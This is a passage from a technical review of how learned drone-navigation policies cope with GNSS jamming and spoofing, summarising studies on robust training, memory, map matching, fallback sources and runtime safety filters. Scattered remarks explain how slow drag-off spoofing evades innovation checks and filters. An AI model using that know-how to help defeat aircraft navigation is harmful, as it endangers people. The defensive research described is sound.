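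average loss from one false observation ≤ *Q*_max · √(2*B*)

In the example above, the sum of differences is 0.4 and the square root is 0.43, so the inequality is fairly tight. Adding up the losses over all future steps, each with probability *R* and discounted by γ, gives

total loss ≤ γ*R* / (1 − γ) · *Q*_max · √(2*B*)

The loss therefore grows at most in proportion to *R*. But with Zongo and colleagues' γ of 0.99, the first factor is 99*R*, or about 35 when *R* is 0.35. Total reward lies between −*Q*_max and *Q*_max, so no loss can exceed 2*Q*_max, and the bound is informative only when *B* is below about 0.0017. The divergence in the example is more than fifty times that. The paper gives no measured value of *B*, so the formula explains why the invariance penalty should help but does not guarantee a safe flight. The formula also concerns average reward, while a safety case would need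 the probability of a collision.

### Near mid-air collisions

Zongo and colleagues flew 100 simulated episodes at each level of corruption and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two drones come within 100 metres of each other. The ordinary policy had almost none up to an *R* of about 0.25, but the count then rose steeply, to about 18 per episode at 0.95. The robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35 and reached about 5 per episode at 0.95, although its training had gone no higher than 0.5. With true observations, the two policies were about equally safe.

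The robust policy thus tolerates only slightly more corruption before it starts to fail, but it fails much less badly. The ordinary policy tolerated up to a quarter of its observations being false, probably in part because the next true observation usually arrives within a second or two and one wrong action changes the speed by only 2.57 metres a second.

Both penalties were necessary. With the invariance penalty alone, the policy had many near collisions even when every observation was true. With the anchoring penalty alone, it flew well at low corruption but got sharply worse once *R* passed about 0.5.

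Zongo and colleagues compared their policy only with the ordinary policy. They acknowledge that their results show the value of training on false positions but not the value of calculating the worst ones. Adding random errors of the same size in training would be simpler and might work as well.

### Errors that persist

Zongo and colleagues resample the corruption every second, so it does not represent a slow drag-off, in which the false position drifts gradually away from the true one. They expect their policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. A sudden 60-metre jump is also easier to recognise than a slow drift. Their drones cruise at 20 metres a second, so a policy with some memory could learn to discount a position that moves 60 metres too far in one second.

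*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains policies against errors that persist from one step to the next. The adversary must keep each error below a limit ε, as usual, and the change in error between steps below a smaller limit, typically ε/5. Although the second limit leaves the adversary fewer options, errors that stay in one direction can do more damage than errors that alternate. In simulations of walking bodies, a policy from an earlier robust method stayed upright when only the first limit applied but tended to fall to one side when both did.

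One remedy is to treat training as a game between policies and adversaries. The algorithm keeps a collection of each. It trains a new policy against a mixture of the existing adversaries, then a new adversary against a mixture of the existing policies, and repeats this until neither side can gain much. On five simulated bodies, the resulting policies withstood both kinds of error better than earlier methods. However, the algorithm has to train many policies to obtain one usable result.

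Even this adversary is fast for a spoofing attack. If ε were 60 metres and each step lasted one second, it could move the reported position by 12 metres a second and would reach the 60-metre limit after five seconds. A real drag-off can be much slower and has no such limit.

### Curriculum training against spoofing

A curriculum starts with easy training conditions and makes them harder in stages. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) uses one to train a simulated drone that flies to a goal among moving obstacles. The drone observes the goal and the obstacles relative to its own satellite-derived position, so a false fix shifts them all together.

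The process begins with a policy that has already learned to cope with disturbances to its actions. It then receives false observations whose strength rises from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. The danger is that strong false observations spoil what the critic learned earlier. To prevent this, the method tracks the critic's one-step error:

error = reward + γ · *Q*(next step) − *Q*(this step)

At each level, the algorithm collects one batch of these errors from the current critic and another from a frozen copy saved at the end of the previous level. It sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between matching entries, which gives the Wasserstein distance. For the lists 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 4, the distance is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1. The algorithm then adjusts the current critic to reduce this distance. Larger steps in strength, of 1.0 or 2.0, gave worse policies.

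Panda and colleagues tested the curriculum policy on two kinds of spoofing absent from its training. In the first, a fixed offset shifted the drone's reported position for the whole flight. The curriculum policy reached the goal within 500 steps in 99% to 100% of flights, while the best of the other robust policies did so in about 20% to 24%. An ordinary policy with no protection beat several of the robust ones, which suggests that preparing a policy for one kind of error can make it worse at handling another.

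The second kind of spoofing gradually moved the reported position away from the nearest obstacle, by up to 8 metres, so the drone seemed to have more room than it did. Most policies still reached the destination, but the curriculum policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. The paper attributes this to a more accurate internal picture of the risk. Since the attack switches on only near an obstacle, the policy may instead have kept further away, which would also be useful.

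These are the most encouraging results against spoofing so far, but they have limitations. A flight counts as a success if the drone arrives in time, even if it passed too close to something on the way. The team chose the final policy, from strength 4.0, partly by comparing candidates under a fixed spoofing offset, so the first test was not fully independent of the selection. They also left comparing independently trained policies to future work, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

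### Memory in the policy

A policy that acts only on the current observation cannot use earlier readings to estimate its position when the signal disappears. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, measured how much memory helps. In their test, a simulated robot arm defends an air-hockey goal, and during each shot the puck's position and a visibility flag go to zero for up to 400 milliseconds. Many shots come in pairs that reach almost the same point when tracking stops but then head for opposite sides of the goal. Only the puck's earlier movement distinguishes them.

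With the puck always visible, a policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, the policy with memory saved 96.9% and the one without saved 33.3%. In a separate run, erasing the memory at the moment tracking failed cut the save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%, so the policy was using what it had stored.

The length of the memory mattered more than its form. A policy that kept the last ten observations, about 200 milliseconds, saved 86.0% of shots in the longest of these blackouts. Policies with a continuously updated memory saved about 98%, and the simplest of them, which only adds and scales numbers, did as well as a more complex one.

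The puck slides at a nearly constant speed, so its hidden path is easy to extrapolate. A drone in gusty wind is less predictable, and an outage may last minutes. Fan and Obst also did not test biased or slowly changing errors. On a drone with a navigation filter, the filter already provides much of this memory outside the policy. A learned memory would help most where the policy reads the receiver directly or can remember landmarks as well as speeds.

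In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained the memory separately. A network first learns to reconstruct the scene and copy an expert from demonstrations with randomly blanked observations. A policy for each task then trains on top of it. With half of all observations missing, these policies kept 65% to 80% of their best performance on robot-arm tasks, against 10% to 30% for simpler designs. But if each observation has an even chance of being missing, the chance of losing ten in a row is only about one in a thousand, so most of these gaps are very short.

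Adding a memory does not ensure that training will make use of it. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) reports on vehicles whose thrusters fail. With four faults, policies with a memory succeeded in 1.9% to 4.0% of runs, no better than an ordinary policy at 4.8%. The paper's full method reached 70.2%. The main difference was a critic that received extra information during training, and a policy without memory reached 66.4% with the same critic. Thruster faults change how a vehicle moves, not what it observes, so the comparison with jamming is loose. The technique carries over easily, though. The critic is needed only in training, so it can use the drone's true position even if the policy never receives it.

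### Teachers that see the true position

A teacher policy can also be trained first with the true position from the simulator, which is relatively quick. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only the information a jammed drone would have.

Copying a teacher can work poorly even when the teacher and student receive the same inputs, as in Fan and Obst's study. One student trained only on the teacher's games saved 67.1% of shots with the puck fully visible. Its small mistakes led to situations the teacher had never been in, where it made larger mistakes. Fan and Obst then let students play, recorded what the teacher would have done in each situation they reached, and trained again on both sets of games, which raised the save rate to 98.7%.

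More training data cannot solve the problem if the teacher acts on information that the student lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a line, and its goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can see only one cell ahead. In the training data, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time when the student's view is the same, so the student learns to step left or right at random. On a line that extends 10 cells each way, it takes 81 steps on average to come within sight of either end. Walking steadily in one direction would take 9, but the student never learns this because the teacher has no reason to search.

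A drone whose satellite navigation is jammed over the sea might do best to fly to the coast, find a landmark and continue from there. A teacher policy given the true position would fly straight to the goal, so it would never demonstrate this detour.

Recent methods therefore change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes the teacher for actions that differ from those the student would choose. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the information the teacher can use. Two networks compress the teacher's and the student's observations into codes, and training makes the two codes for the same moment nearly identical while keeping codes for different moments apart. Information that only the teacher has cannot help the codes match, so it tends to drop out. The teacher learns the task from its code alone, and the student's code replaces it when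 the policy is deployed. The reward is not used to train the compression, because it would bring the teacher's private information back into the code.

Mammadov and colleagues report that this produced better students than the existing methods in several simulated tasks. For a jammed drone, the code would keep the true position only as far as the student's camera and other sensors reveal it, so the teacher would benefit from seeking out landmarks. The student's observation would also have to include some history, or the code would lose the last known position too.

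### Signal quality as an input

A policy could also avoid areas with a poor signal if it knew where they were. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Path Planning Under Complicated Constraints* (2025) gave a simulated quadcopter a forecast of the satellite signal quality around it as it flew through a model of Indianapolis. The forecast used dilution of precision, a measure of how much the arrangement of the visible satellites magnifies errors in the measured distances. The reward discouraged the policy from entering areas where this value was poor.

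The paper's abstract reports a 36% gain in mission success from including signal quality in training. Its conclusion gives the same figure for using a larger forecast area instead of a smaller one, so it is unclear how much the policy gained from having the forecast at all. The forecast depends on buildings and satellite orbits, so it would not show a jammer. A drone in a war would need live measurements of interference, and even these would not help it find a better route if jamming covered the whole area.

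*Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning for GPS-Denied Navigation* (Weilheimer, 2025) replaces the lost position with an estimate. The drone had GPS on an earlier visit to the area but must now navigate without it. The system estimates the drone's position by comparing its surroundings with an earlier reference map, then passes the estimate to the policy. This works only where a usable map exists and the ground still resembles it.

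### Retraining, fine-tuning or one policy for both conditions

A designer can train a new policy without the signal, adapt an existing policy, or train one policy from the start for both good and bad signals.

| Approach | Training cost | With a good signal | With a false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy without satellite input | A full training run | Cannot use it | Unaffected, if no other input depends on satellites |
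| Adapting an existing policy | A shorter run on top of the first | Little or no loss if training protects the old behaviour | Depends on the errors in training |
| One policy for both from the start | One run, often harder | Sometimes a small loss | Dropout alone does not help |

Computing power is a modest obstacle for small policies. The curriculum of Panda and colleagues took 2.35 hours on one desktop graphics card, after the initial training. Zongo and colleagues trained for two million steps, and Sur and colleagues needed 20 million for each StarCraft II policy. Shikada and colleagues' robot used a network of about 471 million parameters and also needed 100 human demonstrations per task. The extra work ends with training, so it doesn't slow the drone in flight. Repeating the tests may be a larger obstacle, since every retrained policy can behave differently from the one that passed.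 Where retesting takes too long, a protection that works during flight, like the one in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, can supplement or replace retraining.

A spoofer cannot mislead a policy trained without satellite input, but the policy also loses the use of a correct satellite position when one is available. A vehicle can avoid that loss by carrying a second policy that uses satellite input and switching between the two. This works under jamming, when the receiver reports the failure. Under spoofing, the switch would need some other sign that the position is false.

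Adapting an existing policy can damage what it already does well. Zongo and colleagues found severe damage without the anchoring penalty, but no loss of safety on true observations with it. Training a single policy for both conditions has had more mixed results. Sensor dropout reduced the performance of Liu and colleagues' car only slightly, but noise training made the Cranfield robot crash more often, even on clean maps.

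Performance on unfamiliar faults is the hardest to predict. The policies in these studies were mostly trained on errors that were brief or independent of one another, because those are easy to simulate, but a jammed or spoofed drone faces errors that last. A more realistic training set would include outages of several minutes, with the inertial drift they cause, as well as fixed offsets and slow drag-offs. It would also leave out at least one kind of fault for the final test, because testing only on faults used in training doesn't show how a policy handles unfamiliar ones. None of these studies tested a single policy against both a long outage and a slow drag-off.

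## Correcting the position input without retraining

A designer who cannot retrain a policy, or does not want to repeat its tests, can still change the position it receives. The designer can take the position from a source that does not use satellites, or keep the doubtful satellite position but allow for its possible error before the policy acts on it. Neither method changes the weights, so the policy keeps what it learned about avoiding obstacles or other aircraft. It also depends on position as much as before, so errors in the substitute can still lead to wrong actions.

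### Positions without satellites

Some position sources measure only how the drone has moved since its last known position, so their errors add up. Others compare the drone's surroundings with a map, and each successful match replaces the accumulated error with the error of that one match. An accurate record of relative movement does not prove that the drone has reached its destination (Amiri, 2026, *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*), because the recorded track can have the right shape but be in the wrong place.

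Almost every drone carries inertial sensors, but their position error grows at least as fast as the square of time. *Drift Improvement with Reinforcement Training* (Onners, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a US Navy report, gives typical limits on how long these sensors can be used to navigate without satellites: less than a minute for industrial-grade sensors ($100 to $1,000), less than ten minutes for tactical-grade sensors ($5,000 to $50,000), and several hours for navigation-grade sensors.

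Onners and colleagues tried to extend these times with reinforcement learning. While satellite navigation works, their system compares the raw inertial readings with the satellite-corrected position and learns to adjust the readings. When the signal disappears, it keeps adjusting them in the same way. In tests on a road vehicle this reduced the position error, though some learning algorithms did better than others. A simpler method for ground vehicles is to remove the accumulated speed error whenever the speed sensor shows that the vehicle has stopped, since its true speed is then zero. A hovering drone can't use this method because the wind may be moving it.

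Visual odometry estimates the drone's movement between successive camera images and adds up the estimates. Its error grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent error of 1 centimetre, the typical error after 100 steps is √100 × 1 = 10 centimetres, but if every error points the same way, the total is 1 metre. Heading errors are often worse, since an error of one degree puts the drone about 17 metres to the side after a kilometre. The method needs visible texture, enough light and a steady camera.

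Matching sensor readings to a stored map stops the position error from growing. Visual place recognition compares the camera image with earlier pictures of the area, and terrain matching compares measured heights with an elevation map. According to the Belfer Center, cruise missiles used both methods in the 1980s. Cloud, unusual light and a change of season can cause visual place recognition to fail. Terrain matching works through cloud but does badly over flat ground. Both methods can match the wrong place if two places are similar, and a false match may do more damage than slow drift.

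Magnetic navigation uses small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field in the same way. It works in the dark and over water, but no detailed magnetic map of the whole world is publicly available. The tests that the Belfer Center cites used full-size aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a small drone, whose motors produce their own magnetic fields.

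Drones in a group can also measure the distances between them by radio. These distances determine the group's shape but not its place on the map. Pooling the drones' own position estimates helps somewhat. If 16 drones drift independently, the average of their errors is typically a quarter of one drone's error, but that average still grows over time.

Some members of the group therefore need a position from elsewhere. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls these positions anchors and combines them with the measured distances to correct the other drones' positions. In a simulated swarm of eight, this left an error of 0.39 metres, while the spoofed GPS positions had drifted by 10.1 metres. The error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false, but rose to 2.27 metres when half were false. When all the anchors drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple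 check detected the attack only 12% of the time. Comparing against a period when the signals were known to be good raised the detection rate to 97%.

Some tasks need no map position. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) flew three small quadcopters in an evenly spaced circle around a moving ground vehicle. Each drone used only its own motion estimate and its position relative to the vehicle and its neighbours. The drones were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room supplied the relative positions, with noise added. The test also assumed that nothing blocked a drone's view. The test therefore supports the control method much more than the sensing.

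### Kilometre-long flights with a height map

The most informative outdoor test of map matching comes from a competition at Erding airbase in Bavaria, where drones had to fly a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system.

The drone's lidar builds a height map of a square 30 to 60 metres wide around the drone. The software keeps only edges where the height changes by more than 5 metres, mostly those of buildings and trees, and compares them with the edges in a public elevation map. Because it compares changes in height, the method works without a precise measurement of the drone's altitude.

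One patch of trees can look much like another, so the software tracks many possible positions at once. It moves them all according to visual odometry and the compass. After every 10 metres of flight, it favours those where the observed edges fit the map and discards many of the others. The estimate is the centre of the largest remaining cluster, because an average of all the candidates could lie between two clusters.

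The table gives the typical error (root mean square) over each of the six competition flights:

| Area | Distance flown | Odometry with compass | With height map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

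Werner and colleagues reported an overall error below 11 metres with the height map, compared with up to 53 metres for odometry alone. The map helped most when odometry had drifted far, but made the estimate slightly worse in the last two flights. Those two differences may be measurement error, because the team had no satellite reference and reconstructed the true path by hand from landmarks located to within 5 metres. Over open fields the system had few edges to match and relied mostly on odometry.

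In an earlier flight with satellite positions as a reference, the team deliberately started the estimate about 32 metres from the true position. The error fell to about 4 metres by the end, after the lidar had detected some trees. Such recovery matters under jamming because a drone may have drifted for some time before it reaches ground with usable features.

No flight covered the full 9 kilometres. The flights ended because of low batteries or technical faults, not because the drone was lost. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Teams that tried to match camera images with satellite pictures found the method very unreliable at such low heights. The winning drone used a conventional route planner, so the flights show how accurate the substitute position was, but not how a learned policy would have responded to its errors.

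### Swapping the source under a fixed policy

The most direct tests of that response come from indoor robot research. In the standard task, a simulated robot in an unfamiliar building receives a goal relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 36 centimetres of the goal. Researchers call the robot's exact position a "GPS and compass" reading, but the simulator supplies it directly.

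The policy receives the goal's distance and direction, so any program that keeps those numbers up to date can replace the exact position. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) uses one network to estimate the robot's movement from its images and a separate policy to decide where to go. If the robot's movements become less precise, the designer can retrain the movement estimator without changing the policy.

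Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, show that a policy's success depends heavily on what replaces the exact position. An existing policy succeeded in 99.6% of runs with an exact position and perfect sensors and movement, but in only 0.3% without an exact position and with imperfect sensors and movement. Zhao and colleagues trained a visual odometry network on a million pairs of images to estimate movement, then connected it to a policy trained with exact positions. Without retraining, that policy succeeded in 69.8% of runs on the public benchmark. Fine-tuning it on the estimated positions raised this to 71.7%.

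Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, repeated the swap with a better odometry network and no fine-tuning. The table compares the success rates in the two studies' own validation tests, all with noisy sensors and movements:

| Test | Exact position | Visual odometry, policy unchanged | Visual odometry, policy fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
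| Zhao and colleagues | 97% | 81% | 82% |
| Partsey and colleagues, same building collection | 99.8% | 96.0% | not tested |
| Partsey and colleagues, different building collection | 94.4% | 79.4% | not tested |

The loss in Zhao and colleagues' results can be split in roughly the same way as in the StarCraft II results, into a part caused by errors in the estimated position and a part caused by the policy's unfamiliarity with those errors. Fine-tuning recovered only one of the 16 points lost by switching to odometry, so most of the loss seems to come from the position errors themselves. A longer run might have recovered more, since the fine-tuning used 14.7 million frames and the original training used billions.

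Partsey and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They kept the policy's weights fixed and improved only the odometry, which raised the success rate from 64.0% to 96.0%. Increasing the odometry training data from half a million to five million image pairs contributed most. Giving the network the robot's most recent action as input added about 8 points.

That network worked much less well in unfamiliar surroundings. Replacing the exact position with its estimate lowered the score by 15 points in the second building collection, compared with less than 4 in the first. The policy itself transferred fairly well, so the odometry was the weak part. Partsey and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot without adapting it. It covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but succeeded in one of nine runs, mainly because it didn't stop close enough to the goal.

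Correcting the position input can take a lot of training even when the policy is left unchanged. Training the best odometry network took about 5,000 hours of graphics-card time, and a robot that moves differently would probably need a new network. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Visual Odometry and Action Integration for PointGoal Navigation in Indoor Environment*, reduced part of this work by training visual odometry without recorded true positions. They also added a learned module that uses the robot's own actions to update its estimated location, so their method does more than replace the position input.

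### A camera-based position outdoors

In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Dutta, Gupta and colleagues tested a learned policy outdoors with two sources of position. They had trained the policy in simulation with small random errors in its position. On the real drone, it received depth images and the difference between its estimated position and the goal. It flew around pillars to a point about 25 metres away.

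The drone took its position from a commercial camera unit that combines visual odometry with inertial sensors in 18 flights, and from satellite navigation in six others. It completed every flight without a collision, but it stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal with the camera unit, compared with 0.81 metres with satellite navigation. The camera-based position had drifted by up to 3 metres after flights of only about nine seconds.

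The paper nevertheless reports a 100% success rate for both. A flight counted as a success if the drone stopped within a metre of the goal according to the positioning device in use, so if the device drifted, a miss could count as a success. The team also measured the actual distance to the goal with a tape. They flew each of nine combinations of start point and obstacles twice with the camera unit, and the average distance was above a metre for all nine. At least one flight in each pair, and so at least nine of the 18, must have stopped more than a metre from the goal.

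The comparison is not perfectly matched, because all the satellite flights took place in a courtyard and two-thirds of the camera flights in an open field. But it does show that the position estimate affected where the policy stopped. Drift in the estimate made it stop in the wrong place but did not affect the depth images it used to avoid pillars. A policy that used a stored map to avoid obstacles would also have risked hitting them.

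### Ordered fallback

Since every source fails somewhere, a drone can carry several and use them in a fixed order. The Belfer Center proposes starting with visual place recognition, followed by terrain matching, magnetic matching and finally inertial navigation. The first three each report a confidence with every position. If that confidence is below a set threshold, the system tries the next source:

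| Source | Typical reason for low confidence | Next source |
|---|---|---|
| Visual place recognition | Cloud, changed light or season | Terrain matching |
| Terrain matching | Flat or featureless ground | Magnetic matching |
| Magnetic matching | No sufficiently detailed map | Inertial navigation |

Inertial navigation is the last fallback because it always produces a position estimate. Its error grows without limit, so the drone must switch to another source as soon as one gives a good match.

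The Belfer Center built a browser simulation to illustrate the idea. On a 25-kilometre route with 44 checkpoints under complete cloud, visual recognition produced no positions, terrain matching produced 31 and magnetic matching produced 10. The system thus obtained a position at 93% of checkpoints, with a median error of 21 metres, and fell back to inertial navigation at the other three. This shows that the switching works as designed, but not that real sensors would do as well. The program assumes that terrain matching has about a 78% chance of succeeding. The route crosses Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, a low island surrounded by water, where a real system would have very little terrain to match.

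Jamming by itself triggers the switch away from satellite navigation. A slow drag-off, in which false signals gradually pull the position estimate off course, passes the innovation test, so the drone never falls back unless another source runs alongside the receiver and its readings conflict with the receiver's. That source should also be a different type of sensor. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, adding one sensor of a different type correctly distinguished an attack from a fault in the anchors in all 40 trials where the two had looked the same.

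A source's reported confidence can be wrong. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) distinguishes integrity from credibility. Integrity means keeping the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without warning below the operation's limit. Credibility means that the evidence justifies the stated uncertainty. A fallback system needs credibility most, because an overconfident source prevents the switch to a better one. Dutta and colleagues' camera unit placed the drone within a metre of the goal every time, so a rule that trusted its position would not have switched to another source.

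Amiri notes that an abrupt change of position source can also disrupt both the position estimate and the control of the aircraft. Suppose inertial drift has put the estimate 150 metres to one side when terrain matching becomes available. Correcting the error at once changes the drone's course by less than 2 degrees if the goal is five kilometres away, but by about 37 degrees if it is 200 metres away. A learned policy that has never encountered such a jump in training may respond badly. Spreading the correction over several seconds would make the course change gentler, but the drone would use a position known to be wrong in the meantime. Werner and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by weighing odometry and map matches together throughout the flight.

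### Filtering actions or observations

A substitute position source helps little if the drone depends on positions that others broadcast, as the delivery drones in the March 2026 study by Zongo and colleagues do. Better odometry on one drone would correct only its own row in the traffic table.

In July 2026, Zongo and Wei tested a different kind of protection for the same task in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They did not change the weights of the policy, which was trained only on accurate positions. The speed steps were again 2.57 metres a second and the minimum distance 100 metres, and each episode had about 65 drones.

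Their fault model adds an error to every observation:

reported value = true value + *R* · (largest misleading error)

The largest error is 60 metres in each coordinate and 2 metres a second in speed, the same as in March. *R* ranges from 0 (an accurate signal) to 1 (the full error). The errors always hide danger by making neighbours appear further away and closing more slowly than they are.

Both tested filters begin by calculating a worst case. The drone does not know *R*, so the designer chooses an assumed level, *R*_max. The filter then finds the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported one. For each pair of drones, it moves each drone *R*_max · 60 metres towards the other and raises their closing speed in a similar way.

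An action filter gives the policy the original report, then checks the policy's chosen action against the worst-case picture. If the action fails a safety rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes. An observation filter gives the policy the worst-case picture instead of the original report and carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

### One encounter in numbers

Suppose two drones fly east along the same route. According to the reports, the rear drone is 240 metres behind and flying at 22 metres a second, while the front one flies at 20. The gap is closing at 2 metres a second, so the rear drone has (240 − 100) / 2 = 70 seconds before the gap falls below the 100-metre limit.

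With *R*_max at 0.7, the filter allows for a position error of 0.7 × 60 = 42 metres for each drone. The two drones could therefore be 84 metres closer than reported, which leaves a gap of 156 metres. The filter also allows for a speed error of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 metres a second for each drone, which changes their speeds to 23.4 and 18.6 metres a second and raises the closing speed to 4.8. The time to the limit falls to (156 − 100) / 4.8, or about 12 seconds.

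If the real *R* is 0.5, the true gap is 180 metres and the true closing speed is 4 metres a second, which leaves 20 seconds. The reported picture is far too optimistic, and the filtered picture is somewhat too pessimistic. A policy that has learned to slow down for close traffic would probably hold its speed if given the reported picture and slow down if given the filtered one.

The action filter needs a formula for safety. For one drone following another, the paper's formula comes to

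*h* = gap² − 100² − α · gap · closing speed

Here α sets how heavily the closing speed counts. With α at 5 seconds, the worst-case picture gives *h* = 24,336 − 10,000 − 3,744 = 10,592. The rule is that *h* may fall by at most a fifth in the next second, so any action that keeps it above 8,474 passes:

| Action of the rear drone | *h* one second later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 11,931 | Passes |
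| Hold speed | 9,233 | Passes |
| Speed up | 6,614 | Fails |

The action filter therefore allows the policy to hold its speed. At these speeds, the filter would first force it to slow down when the reported gap reached about 223 metres, which would still be early enough in a case this simple. With several drones on crossing routes, however, a speed that is acceptable for the next second can lead to a conflict half a minute later.

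The 84-metre figure applies along one axis of the map. On a diagonal, the same shifts can bring two drones up to 119 metres closer together. The published formula also overestimates the worst-case distance when drones are almost level on one axis. If the two drones above were 10 metres apart sideways, the formula would shift them past each other until they were 74 metres apart in that direction. It would then give a distance of 173 metres, although the real worst case is still 156.

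### Near collisions with each filter

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes at each of 21 levels of *R* and counted near mid-air collisions. With *R*_max at 0.7, the averages per episode were:

| Actual *R* | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all 21 levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

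The observation filter removed about 90% of the near collisions and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. The action filter made no measurable difference to safety at any value of *R*_max, even with *R*_max at 1 and little real error, when it overrode the policy at almost every step.

The paper attributes the difference to the safety rule, which looks one second ahead and can interrupt the sequences of speed changes that the policy learned over millions of steps for resolving conflicts. This seems plausible, but the action filter may also have been badly tuned. It did worst when the closing speed counted heavily. At α = 20 seconds it was worse than no filter, and its results were better at α = 1 second. The observation filter did about equally well at every value of α tested.

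With a clean signal, the observation filter raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08, or from two to eight near collisions in 100 episodes. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. The effect is probably real, though, because the more cautious setting of *R*_max = 1 also increased near collisions when the signal was good. A drone that slows down for a nonexistent conflict may get in the way of the one behind it. Slowing down more often should also lengthen flights, but the study did not measure by how much.

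With *R*_max set to 0.1, the filter allowed for too little error and hardly helped once *R* reached 0.25. Zongo and Wei chose 0.7 after trying five values in the same simulations, so the results might be slightly worse in a new setting.

### The case for action filters

An action filter has a mathematical guarantee, an advantage that these counts don't reflect. If *h* is zero or more now, and every action keeps at least 80% of it, then *h* can never become negative. This holds whatever the policy learned, even if it behaves strangely. An observation filter has no such guarantee, because it relies on the policy to respond sensibly to the observations it receives. Zongo and Wei accept that an action filter may be justified despite its weaker results where a regulator requires proof that a limit will hold.

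The guarantee holds only if the true error is within the assumed limits, the prediction of the next second is right, and at least one action passes the rule. If no action passes, the filter picks the least bad one and the guarantee no longer holds. In the simulations some action almost always passed, yet near collisions continued at about the usual rate, so another condition must have failed in those encounters.

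The test was also difficult for action filters because the safety formula was written by hand and added to an already trained policy that could choose among only three speed changes. Zongo and Wei cite other research in which a learned safety function and a policy worked well when trained together. An observation filter could also run before an action filter, but the study did not test that combination.

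### The March and July fault models

Both papers use the letter *R* for the severity of the fault, but they define it differently:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of *R* | Probability that an observation is false | Size of the error in every observation |
| Position error at *R* = 0.35 | Up to 60 m in 35% of observations, none in the rest | Up to 21 m in every observation |
| Direction of the error | Whatever the critic rates worst | Makes traffic look safer |
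| Heading | Wrong by up to 5 degrees | Always correct |

If the adversary always uses the full error, the average position error at a given *R* is the same in both models. The July version resembles lasting interference more closely because the drone never gets an accurate observation. The errors in the July version also point in the direction that a spoofer trying to cause a collision would choose.

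The near-collision totals in the two studies are not comparable, although both count near mid-air collisions per episode with a limit of 100 metres. At an *R* of 0.25, the ordinary policy had almost no near collisions in the March study and 0.19 per episode in the July study. At the top of the scale, it had about 18 in March and 0.67 in July. The different meanings of *R* could explain the first gap but not the second, because near *R* = 1 practically every observation in both models has the full error. The second gap might come from the direction of the errors, the heading or the way of counting a pair that stays too close for several seconds. The July figures therefore don't show that filtering works better than the robust training in the March paper, and Zongo and Wei did not test the two together.

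### When the assumed limits are wrong

The observation filter treats the reported heading as correct because it comes from a compass and inertial sensors, not satellites. That is reasonable against a satellite spoofer, but compasses fail for other reasons. In some parts of the Erding course, Werner and colleagues' compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees. For a drone flying at 20 metres a second, a 30-degree heading error produces a sideways speed error of 10 metres a second, five times the largest speed error in Zongo and Wei's model. A head-on encounter could then look like a harmless crossing.

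The assumed limit on the position error is a more serious weakness. Zongo and Wei suggest an *R*_max of 0.7 to 1 for streets between tall buildings, or 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. A spoofer can move a reported position by kilometres, so allowing for 42 metres makes almost no difference. If every drone has the same false offset, their relative positions remain correct and the filter only makes them more cautious.

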